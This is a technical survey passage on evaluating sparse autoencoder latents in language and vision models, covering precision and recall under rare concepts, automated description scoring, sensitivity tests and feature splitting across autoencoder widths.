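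Even before any breakdown by subtype, precision and recall can hint at a feature's scope. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that high precision with low recall points to a neuron for something narrower than the concept, and low precision with high recall to something broader. They examined one neuron of each kind in Pythia 6.9B, an open language model. A neuron with high recall and low precision for passive verbs fired on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other past participles. Another, with high precision and low recall for verbs in general, fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Both neurons followed grammatical boundaries, though not those of the categories the researchers had started with. High recall with low precision doesn't always indicate a broader concept, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can show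 the same pattern.

### When the concept is rare

Precision also depends on how common the concept is. Let π be the share of inputs within the concept, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate (the share of inputs outside the concept on which the latent fires). Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For the mathematics latent, r is 0.81 and f is 0.09. If 1% of real inputs are mathematical, then 10,000 texts contain 100 mathematical ones, and the latent fires on 81 of them. It also fires on 891 of the other 9,900. Precision falls from 90% to about 8%, and F1 from 0.85 to 0.15, although the latent is the same. Accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly, would not help here, because the latent would score 91% and one that never fires would score 99%.

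The ratio r/f does not depend on π. It is 9 for this latent, so a firing multiplies the odds that a text is mathematical by 9. When the concept is rare and the odds start at 1 to 99, a firing raises them only to 9 to 99, so the text is still probably not mathematical.

The 8% is probably too low, since most of the test set's negatives are near-misses. If the latent fired on only 2 of the 250 unrelated texts, and ordinary text resembled that group, precision at a 1% rate would be about 51%. It is better to measure precision in use directly, by running the latent on a large sample of the intended text and labelling a few hundred randomly chosen firings, though this doesn't measure recall.

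Gurnee and colleagues show why that check is needed. One neuron scored an F1 above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section titles, which are so rare among randomly chosen non-title tokens that they had little effect on the score.

A test set made only of near-misses can mislead in the opposite way. The same researchers looked for neurons that respond to compound terms such as "social security" and used phrases containing only one of the two words as negatives. Many neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly but fired on many unrelated phrases when tested on a much wider range of text. The 250 unrelated texts in the mathematics set only partly guard against this, because a latent that fires on one unrelated text in 500 has about a 60% chance of firing on none of them.

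*Beyond SAEs* deals with rare concepts by reporting the area under the precision–recall curve. The curve shows precision at each level of recall as the threshold falls, and the area is roughly the average precision along it, so the score doesn't depend on any one threshold. But it still depends on how common the concept is in the test data. A monitor also has to run at one threshold, where its precision may be much worse than the average.

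### The first-letter test

Whether a word starts with S is not open to disagreement, unlike whether a text is mathematical. Chanin and colleagues used first letters to test latents as detectors in Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model a prompt with a few completed lines, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activations at the token "dog". The model usually completed such lines correctly, so it must have had access to the word's first letter.

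The researchers trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the remaining 20%. The latents came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. The researchers used autoencoders with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 and a wide range of L0 values. In each autoencoder, they chose the latent with the highest cosine similarity to each letter's probe and scored it on the same held-out tokens.

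Average F1 varied widely between autoencoders, but none matched the probes. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0. A plausible reason is that when few latents can be active on a token, more specific latents often fire instead of the general one for its first letter, while when many can be active, letter latents also fire on tokens that don't start with their letter.

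The best average F1 came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 differed by letter. It was around 30 to 50 for many letters, but for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available. An average over letters can therefore hide the same kind of variation as an average over branches of mathematics.

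The probes have some advantage over the latents because only the probes were trained on labels, so we should expect some gap in F1. But the gap cannot be due to vague labels, and it cannot be due to missing information because the probes used the same activations. The errors of individual latents are more informative than the size of the gap. One latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 and fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", which the probe classified correctly.

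It is less clear how far the results extend to other concepts. First letters are 26 versions of one concept, and each depends on a single token, regardless of context. A topic such as mathematics depends on many tokens, so its latents could behave quite differently.

### Anthropic's early tests

Before the first-letter study, Anthropic's researchers had tested a few latents against proxies, which are formulas that estimate whether a string belongs to a context. Bricken and colleagues' proxies for their 2023 paper had the form

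$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)},$$

where s is a string of tokens. The denominator came from the overall frequencies of the tokens. For DNA, the numerator treated s as a random sequence of the letters A, T, C and G. For Arabic and Hebrew, it relied on the ranges of character codes reserved for each script. The fourth context was base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The researchers compared each latent with its proxy by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in exact proportion. For Arabic, they used 40 million tokens.

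| Latent | Correlation with proxy | A source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy rejects sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other latents cover the prefix "al-" and the first tokens of split characters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another latent fires on the first part of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal numbers, which have their own latent |

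These correlations are hard to interpret as detection scores. For DNA and base64, much of the disagreement between latent and proxy came from errors in the proxy. When the DNA latent fired and its proxy did not, nearly all the examples the researchers inspected were real DNA sequences. Correlation also depends on how strongly a latent fires, so a latent that fires on exactly the right tokens but with varying strength will score below 1. And because precision and recall both affect correlation, we can't tell from a score of 0.55 whether the Hebrew latent misses Hebrew text or fires on other text.

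The precision figures are more informative. Precision was 81% for the Arabic latent and 90% for the mathematics latent, but Arabic script is so rare in the data that a firing of the Arabic latent multiplied the odds of Arabic script by about 3,300, while a firing of the mathematics latent multiplied the odds of mathematics by 9. Part of that difference arises because the Arabic latent was tested against ordinary text and the mathematics latent mostly against near-misses. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these latents because the contexts were easy to define, and the language model they studied had only one layer.

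No such formula exists for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues (2024) instead asked a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a latent's label fitted the text on which the latent fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They did this for four latents, with about 1,000 activations each. The ratings measured precision but not recall, because they covered only text on which the latents fired. Strong activations fitted the labels well, and weak ones fitted less well.

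*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that even the precision is poor once weak activations are included. It estimates, from a rough reading of Anthropic's published chart, that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits less than 10% of the latent's firings and that the typical firing has nothing to do with the bridge. It also proposes checking recall by searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and measuring how often the latent fires on it.

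One reply to the critique is to weight each firing by its strength, so that precision becomes the share of the latent's total activation that falls within the concept. If a latent fires on 100 mentions of the bridge with a value of 20 and on 1,000 unrelated tokens with a value of 1, its ordinary precision is 9% and its weighted precision is 67%. Weighted precision suits a study of the latent's effect on the model's output, but ordinary precision is the right measure for an alarm that goes off at every firing.

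## Testing a feature without a labelled concept

An autoencoder can have a million latents, too many to build a labelled test set for each one, and most have no proposed concept to test. Researchers therefore rely on language models. One model, the explainer, writes a description of what a latent responds to, and another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the latent fires. Because the description takes the place of the concept, a poor score may be due to a fault in either the description or the latent.

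### Describing a latent and scoring the description

This method is called automated interpretability. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues applied it to autoencoder latents in three steps.

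1. They ran the language model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired.
2. For each latent, they showed the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the latent fired, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explainer replied with a short description, such as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".
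3. They gave the scorer the description and a new set of passages, and asked it to predict how the latent would respond to them.

The third step has several versions. Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which the scorer predicts the latent's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL reached 0.8. They also warn that a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at spotting patterns rather than a good description.

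Paulo and colleagues proposed versions that need less compute, in which the scorer makes yes-or-no predictions. In detection, it predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens where the latent fires. A description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 passages. All three scores tracked these ratings loosely, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

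A low score does not always mean a latent is meaningless. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

### How a wrong description can pass

A description can be too narrow, leaving out inputs that activate the latent, or too broad, covering inputs that don't. The examples determine whether the score reveals either error.

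Suppose a latent fires on all mathematics but most strongly on algebra. The explainer is given the top examples, which are all algebra, and describes the latent as "algebra". If the scorer is tested on more top examples and some random text, the description looks perfect. The error shows up only when the test includes weaker activations, such as those on geometry.

Paulo and colleagues observed this pattern in tests on more than 500 latents. They scored each description on 100 passages that activated the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 that did not. Descriptions written from top examples alone were better at ruling out non-activating passages than descriptions written from examples across the whole distribution, but their accuracy fell further on weakly activating passages. Some of the descriptions written from the whole distribution were too broad to be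 informative.

An over-broad description is harder to catch. Suppose a latent fires only on algebra and its description is "mathematics". If 1% of ordinary text is mathematics other than algebra, a random sample of 100 non-activating passages will contain about one that the description wrongly covers. With 100 activating passages added, a perfect scorer would still get about 199 of 200 answers right, even though the latent misses most of mathematics. Near-misses would expose the error, but choosing them requires some idea of what the latent might be confused with. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they need a better way to select non-activating examples.

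Purely random test passages can also fail to show that an explanation is incomplete. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, a scorer given an explanation that mentions only Socrates can get every prediction right by predicting that the latent never fires.

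### Testing the latents that contribute most

Zhang and Wang designed a score, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), to avoid such samples. They group each latent's inputs by low, medium or high activation. In each test question, a language model sees one text from each group and ranks the three by activation, using only the latent's description. The score is the share of questions on which the whole order is correct, so guessing would give about 17%.

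DAME also changes which latents are compared. An ordinary average counts every latent equally, however little it contributes. Zhang and Wang measure a latent's contribution by its dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{a_i(x)}{\sum_{j} a_j(x)}.$$

They rank latents by average dominance and sample from each quarter of the ranking. Latents differ greatly in how much they contribute. Of the thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some autoencoders.

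Across more than 600 autoencoders, descriptions of the most dominant quarter of latents gave the correct order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The dominant latents did worse in 65.2% of the autoencoders. The gap is small and depends on the autoencoder's design. It was 5.1 points in Top-K autoencoders and 5.9 in a variant called BatchTopK. In Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, the dominant latents scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suggest that the high L0 of their Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders may explain the exception. Gemma Scope's autoencoders are JumpReLU, so their dominant latents may not be less interpretable.

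Several checks suggest that the gap isn't only because dominant latents are harder to describe. It persisted on average when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, compared latents that fire equally often, and swapped the language models that wrote and judged the descriptions. They also trained 210 autoencoders on synthetic data with known concepts, which required no descriptions. There too, the firings of dominant latents were less often confined to a single concept. Someone who explains a model's answer through its most active latents may therefore be relying on the latents with the least accurate descriptions.

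The evidence that DAME is better than earlier scores is more limited. In a test on 80 synthetic latents, DAME always scored the correct description higher than one with high and medium activations swapped, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22 latents. But the swap did not change where the latents fired, so yes-or-no scoring had little chance of detecting it.

### Looking for the inputs a latent misses

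None of these scores directly measures how often a latent fails to fire on text that fits its description.

The July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a way to find such text in an existing dataset. The researchers asked Claude to rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens. The snippets rated relevant count as instances of the concept, and the latent's sensitivity is the share of them on which it fires. Claude only has to recognise the concept, which is easier than writing examples that cover all its uses in realistic proportions.

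They tried this on four latents from Templeton and colleagues' study, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Even 160,000 snippets contained too few mentions of the bridge to measure that latent's sensitivity. The loose labels did not describe the other three latents perfectly, and they found some evidence that several latents together represented a broad topic. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and the researchers were unsure whether other latents accounted for all the gaps.

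Generating the text avoids the shortage of rare concepts. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, do this as part of a framework with four measures:

- Clarity compares the latent's activations on texts that a language model writes from the description with its activations on random natural texts. If P is the probability that a generated text activates the latent more strongly than a random one, clarity is |2P − 1|.
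- Responsiveness uses natural texts with a range of activations, which a language model rates for whether they contain the concept. It applies the same formula to the texts with and without the concept.
- Purity is the average precision on those rated texts over all possible cut-offs, so it falls when unrelated texts activate the latent strongly.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the latent's value makes the model write more about the concept.

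Clarity is the closest of the four measures to sensitivity, though it compares activation strengths instead of counting firings. The measures are meant to show why a description and a latent don't match. One latent responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that activated it mentioned belts. Clarity was low because most sentences about belts don't contain the expression. For another latent, the description captured the main concept but purity was low, which Puri and colleagues take as a sign that the latent also responds to other things.

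The belt pattern could come from a faulty description or a faulty latent. A latent for mathematics that failed to fire on much of mathematics could produce the same scores. The natural texts that activated it strongly would all be mathematical, but many of the generated ones would leave it inactive. One way to tell the two cases apart is to rewrite the description and test again. If "under someone's belt" raises clarity, the old description was too broad. If no reasonable description separates the texts that activate the latent from similar ones that don't, the latent is more likely to be at fault.

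Rewriting a latent's description can change its measured clarity considerably. For the same set of latents in a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, average clarity was 0.43 with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, and 0.57 with descriptions by Puri and colleagues. In an autoencoder four times as wide, average clarity was 0.29 with Neuronpedia's descriptions and 0.46 with Puri and colleagues'. Changing the descriptions had about as much effect as changing the width. Puri and colleagues suspect that wider autoencoders divide concepts more finely, which makes an exact description harder to write.

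Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that wider autoencoders had higher scores. The two results are compatible if the latents in wider autoencoders are more specific. Detection and fuzzing take their positive examples from texts on which the latent fires. If the latent stays inactive on other texts that fit its description, its detection and fuzzing scores therefore fall only slightly, but its clarity score does fall.

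A high simulation score cannot replace these checks either. Puri and colleagues studied neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, using descriptions from a system tuned to produce high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had lower purity than the average neuron and only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness.

### Generating new texts from the examples

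Testing a latent without a description avoids errors caused by a bad description. One such test, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, uses the examples that most strongly activate a latent to predict which other texts activate it. This measures whether the latent's activating texts resemble one another. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests the converse, whether new texts that resemble the activating ones also activate the latent.

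The test starts with 15 texts that activate the latent, collected from a sample of 2 million tokens. Ten are top examples, and the other five are drawn with a preference for stronger activations. Each text is cut to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then writes ten similar texts. It is told to keep whatever the examples have in common, vary only what they vary, and mark the tokens that should activate the latent. For a latent that fires on the word "resource" in writing about software, one generated text was a question about how to configure the resource directory in a Python application. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the ten generated texts on which it fires.

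When Tian and colleagues added automatically written descriptions to the instructions, the new texts activated the latents less often. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general, which fits the belt example.

The method works only for some latents, so Tian and colleagues applied two filters. A latent had to have at least 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its examples had to still activate it when shortened. Without the second filter, a latent that needs a long context would appear insensitive only because the new texts were short. Of 10,000 latents sampled from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 1 million latents, 2,061 passed.

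Most of these latents had high sensitivity, but some did not, even among those that scored well on automated interpretability, the usual standard. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Across all 2,061 latents, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24. Some of the disagreement came from noise in the interpretability scores, since latents with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores mostly looked interpretable on inspection.

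Ten texts give only a rough estimate of any one latent's sensitivity. If a latent fires on two of them, the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.51. But chance does not explain the group of 82. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the ten texts were independent, only about two latents would score 0.5 or less.

The more serious worry is that the generated texts might not resemble the examples. To check this, annotators, including at least one of the researchers, compared each of 102 texts with several activating examples for a highly interpretable latent. They did not know where each text came from.

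| Type of text | Number | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the latent, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples; one text unrelated |
| Real text that activated the latent | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
| Generated for a different latent | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

The 79% and 83% are close, although with only 24 real texts the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 93%. Poor generation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. Some latents could still follow a distinction that people overlook, which would make them narrower than they look rather than unreliable.

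Tian and colleagues also checked whether the generated texts copied real examples. A generated text and a real example shared a run of five or more tokens leading up to the activating word in only 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of real examples. A smaller flaw was that about 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the word meant to activate the latent, and these texts failed more often. Eight latents had an interpretability score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero, and the word's early placement may explain the zero for three of them.

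Low sensitivity can have several causes, including absorption, where a narrower latent fires in place of the general one. The test detects the missed texts but does not identify the cause.

Sensitivity also fell as autoencoders became wider. In Gemma Scope, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, depending on L0, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about 1 million. At a given width, sensitivity rose with L0. Both trends remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the latents fire. The decline with width also appeared in seven other sets of autoencoders of different designs, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which were meant to reduce the problems of scaling. The test uses no descriptions, so the decline cannot be due to finer concepts being harder to describe.

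The filters make the size of the decline uncertain. They excluded 51% of latents at the smallest Gemma Scope width in the study and 79% at the largest, so the averages cover about half of the latents at the smallest width and about a fifth at the largest. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues changed the 90% cut-off, but rare latents and those that depend on long contexts were still mostly untested. The finding that 6% of highly interpretable latents have a sensitivity of 0.5 or less therefore applies to fairly common latents that respond to short texts.

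The new texts resemble examples on which the latent already fires, so even a perfect sensitivity score shows only that the latent responds reliably to that kind of text. The examples may not represent the whole concept. For instance, the mathematics latent in the invented test set missed most of the statistics texts. If its 15 examples included no statistics, the generated texts would probably include none either, because the instructions forbid new kinds of variation. Its sensitivity would then be about 0.95, which is its recall on the other three branches, instead of its overall recall of 0.81.

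## One concept divided among several features

In the invented test set, the mathematics latent misses 150 of the 250 statistics texts. If a second latent fires on those 150, the autoencoder covers mathematics with two latents instead of one. A researcher who scores only the best latent will then underestimate how well the autoencoder covers the concept. Scoring the latents together fixes this, but the researcher must then decide how many to include and work out what the group stands for.

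### Width and splitting

Bricken and colleagues first described splitting in 2023, when they compared autoencoders of different widths. In a narrow autoencoder, one latent fired on base64 text. In a wider one, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ASCII characters. Narrow autoencoders also had latents for mathematical text in general, while wider ones had latents for particular kinds of mathematics.

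The training loss gives a reason to expect this. One latent is active on a base64 digit whether it is general or specific, so the sparsity penalty is about the same, but the specific latent can reconstruct the activation more closely. Splitting depends on sparsity as well as width. In the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter in autoencoders with a lower L0.

An autoencoder's width also affects whether a concept gets a latent at all. Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in their widest autoencoder, which had 34 million latents. Concepts that occurred more often in the training data were more likely to have their own latents. They estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion working latents.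 A latent for a rarely mentioned borough reduces the loss on very few tokens, so using that latent for a more common concept lowers the total loss more.

A latent that appears only in the wider of two autoencoders could be a piece of a latent in the narrower one, or it could represent a concept that the narrower one left out.

### Counting the parts

Chanin and colleagues use k-sparse probes to count splits. They raise k from 1 to 15, adding latents in order of their weight in a probe trained on all the latents. If adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split.

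To see what this looks like in the ideal case, suppose n latents each cover an equal share of a concept and never fire outside it. The first k of them together have a precision of 1 and a recall of k/n, so

$$F_1(k) = \frac{2k}{n+k}.$$

When each of the four branches of mathematics has its own latent, F1 rises from 0.40 with one latent to 0.67 with two, 0.86 with three and 1.00 with all four. Each increase is far above 0.03, so the test correctly finds four parts.

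In a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, two latents aligned with the probe for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fired on tokens starting with a lowercase l, such as the "la" in a Croatian word, and latent 7657 fired on tokens starting with a capital L, such as "LIFT" and "Louise". F1 rose sharply when the probe could use both. For the letter N in the same autoencoder, F1 stayed roughly constant as the probe used more latents, which suggests that one latent already captured most of the concept.

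Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 by judgement, after looking at cases like L, where F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1. A different threshold would give a different count. This threshold also makes the test miss some splits. If one latent covers a share s of the concept perfectly and a second covers the rest, adding the second raises F1 by (1 − s)/(1 + s). That is less than 0.03 once s exceeds about 0.94, so the test misses a part that makes up 5% of the concept, even if it is the part most important for a monitor to catch. The test also misses a very fine split, such as 70 latents dividing a concept equally, because no single addition raises F1 by 0.03.

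The test can also give false alarms, for at least three reasons.

- The second latent may correct the first instead of sharing the concept with it. Suppose one latent fires on all 1,000 mathematical texts and on the 250 physics texts, and another fires only on physics. A probe that gives the physics latent a negative weight raises F1 from 0.89 to 1.00, but the physics latent is no part of mathematics.
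- The ranking may put the wrong latent first. The latent with the largest weight in the full probe is not always the best detector on its own, so F1 at k = 1 can be too low, and the next latent then gets credit for more than it adds.
- The held-out set may be small. If only 50 held-out tokens start with a rare letter and the first latent finds 40 of them without false positives, three more hits raise F1 by 0.036.

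Checking the weights and where each latent fires resolves most of these cases. In a genuine split, the latents have positive weights and fire on different instances of the concept, which the size of the increase alone doesn't show.

### Splits that make sense and splits that don't

Chanin and colleagues do not regard the split of L into uppercase and lowercase latents as a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to identify and, for some purposes, two are more useful than one. Someone who knows how the latents divide L can predict which one will fire on a new token and check that together they cover all of L. The base64 latents have the same advantage.

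Other splits have no such logic. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had shown that the model relies partly on whether the correct name comes first or second in the opening clause. This position has only two possible values, so two latents would be enough to represent it.

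Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from these sentences, taken from one attention head (a component that copies information from one token to another). The autoencoders split position among ten or more latents, each active on a small set of sentences with the same position value. The sets hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no meaning that distinguished them. They call this over-splitting, and it happened even though the autoencoders could have used those latents for other properties of the sentences.

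Overfitting to a particular training run explains at most part of the division. When Makelov and colleagues changed the random seed or the training dataset, the new position latents resembled the old ones more than expected by chance.

Their toy model suggests another part of the explanation. The data come from two round clouds of points, so a person would consider an autoencoder with two latents, one per cloud, ideal. Yet Makelov and colleagues showed that an autoencoder with enough randomly chosen latents has a lower total loss, even with unlimited training data. In the version that Shi and colleagues describe, the clouds lie in 100 dimensions, and 1,000 random latents give a lower loss than the best two. This is plausibly because two latents capture little of how the points vary within each cloud, whereas a large set includes some that happen to point towards almost any given point.

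There is some doubt about how general the result is. Makelov and colleagues write that such constructions exist for any weight on the sparsity penalty, while Shi and colleagues report an advantage for weights up to about 7 among the values tested. Either way, the loss can be lower for a solution with finer divisions than the data contain, so it is risky to infer from a split that the network itself distinguishes the parts.

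It does not prove that the split in GPT-2 Small is an artefact. Makelov and colleagues themselves caution that the human definition of position may not belong to the best sparse description of the model's activations. Settling the question would require testing whether the position latents have different effects on the model, and Shi and colleagues found no study that has done this.

### Whether some width gives the right units

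Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that no single width of autoencoder yields a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Their argument casts doubt on the idea that splitting stops at some width, where every latent stands for a basic unit of the model's representation.

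"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by comparing eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two Gemma Scope autoencoders. Its method, stitching, adds latents from a wider autoencoder to a narrower one. If a new latent lowers the reconstruction error, it supplies information that the narrower autoencoder lacked and is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the narrower autoencoder already represented. This kind is called a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the narrower autoencoder.

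Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by how closely their decoder directions matched any direction in the narrower autoencoder. For GPT-2 Small, they classed a latent as novel if its highest cosine similarity was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder were novel compared with the autoencoder half as wide. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the narrower autoencoder have a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower autoencoder's error was 3.29 on inputs that activate this latent and 2.70 on other inputs. The difference was smaller for the wider autoencoder, with errors of 2.52 and 2.23.

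Some reconstruction latents were pieces of a single older latent, as in ordinary splitting, but others resembled several older latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. An autoencoder can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active on each input. With nine latents, it can instead give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so that only one is active on each input. The sparsity penalty favours this second arrangement, which splits "blue" into three latents, one for each shape, and "square" into three, one for each colour. Neither concept then has its own latent, although the network in the example represents colour and shape separately.

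To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 Small autoencoders. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents and represents each direction as a sum of about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, and words starting with a capital E. One for rugby included sports, references to Ireland, and words starting with R. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar width. When they replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from that autoencoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

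They conclude that narrow autoencoders miss some features and that some features in wide ones are combinations, so no width gives a complete set of atomic units. They advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

The evidence that the narrower autoencoder has gaps is stronger than the evidence that wide latents are combinations. The "make sure" latent shows one gap directly, through the narrower autoencoder's errors, although the count of novel latents depends on placing a cut-off at 0.7 in a continuous range of similarities. As Shi and colleagues point out, the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights and does not test activations or interventions, so the evidence for combinations comes only from the latents' directions. If a network had a single, indivisible unit for Einstein, that unit's direction might still be close to those for scientists and German, because all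 three make similar words more likely. The decomposition also explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of each latent may be specific to it.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the decompositions are meaningful by giving a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to pick out the latent from five descriptions. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, which are easy to rule out. A harder test would be to distinguish a latent for Einstein from latents for other German-speaking physicists.

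Some evidence also suggests that latents are stable at a fixed width. Shi and colleagues report a control in which Leask and colleagues trained two autoencoders of width 3,072 from different random seeds. For 94% of the latents in the first, the second had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. So the latents at that width are not arbitrary, even if the choice of width is. The study covers two language models and no autoencoder as wide as Templeton and colleagues' largest, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. A finding that a concept has split therefore applies to a particular autoencoder and may be false at another width.

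### Matching groups of latents to annotated images

The k-sparse probe adds latents in order of their weights. Klotz and colleagues instead choose each new latent for what it adds to the group, using images that people have labelled with attributes such as the pattern on a bird's breast. Their procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, treats each latent as either on or off and works as follows.

1. Find the latent that best matches the images with the attribute.
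2. Set aside the images on which it fires.
3. Find the latent that best matches the remaining images with the attribute, and add it to the group. The group counts as active when any of its latents fires.
4. Repeat until a new latent no longer raises the group's F1 or the group reaches a maximum size.

The best score for choosing a latent in steps 1 and 3 is F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight. Suppose that, in the mathematics test set, latent A fires on 900 of the 1,000 mathematical texts and on 600 of the 1,000 negatives, while latent B fires on 500 mathematical texts and nothing else. A has the higher F1, 0.72 against 0.67, but its 600 false positives stay in the group, so even a perfect partner can raise the group's F1 only to 0.77. B has the higher F0.5, 0.83 against 0.64, and a partner that fires only on the other 500 mathematical texts raises the group's F1 to 1.00.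 In Klotz and colleagues' tests, choosing by F1 likewise began well and then stalled.

The "any of them fires" rule suits a concept divided into subtypes, but not every kind of division. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with the example of "striped belly", which an autoencoder might divide into a latent for stripes and a latent for the belly. A group that is active when either latent fires will also respond to striped wings and plain bellies. Detecting a striped belly requires both to fire, as in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic example, where a concept needed seven latents at once. A k-sparse probe can handle both kinds of division because it adds up weighted values and compares the sum with a threshold. A rise in F1 under Chanin and colleagues' test may therefore come from a combination like this one rather than a split into subtypes.

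Klotz and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used two labelled collections, one of birds and one of everyday scenes. Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents, but much worse than linear probes on the same data. When the researchers allowed groups of up to 20 latents in one autoencoder, half of the 312 bird attributes needed no more than five. Very few needed more than ten, and they suggest that the autoencoder had not properly learned those attributes.

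A larger dictionary has more latents to search, so it produces more chance matches. To correct for this, they subtracted the score that an untrained autoencoder of the same size gets from the same search. A search for groups in a language model needs a similar baseline.

A matched group may still follow something that merely accompanies the attribute, such as a background. The researchers therefore tested the groups on their edited image pairs, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object had disappeared. For each pair, they checked whether the group for the added attribute switched on and the group for the removed attribute switched off. If Δ_add and Δ_rem are the average changes in the two groups (each change being 1, 0 or −1), the score is

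$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

For the scenes, where nothing is added, Δ_add is zero. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on both collections.

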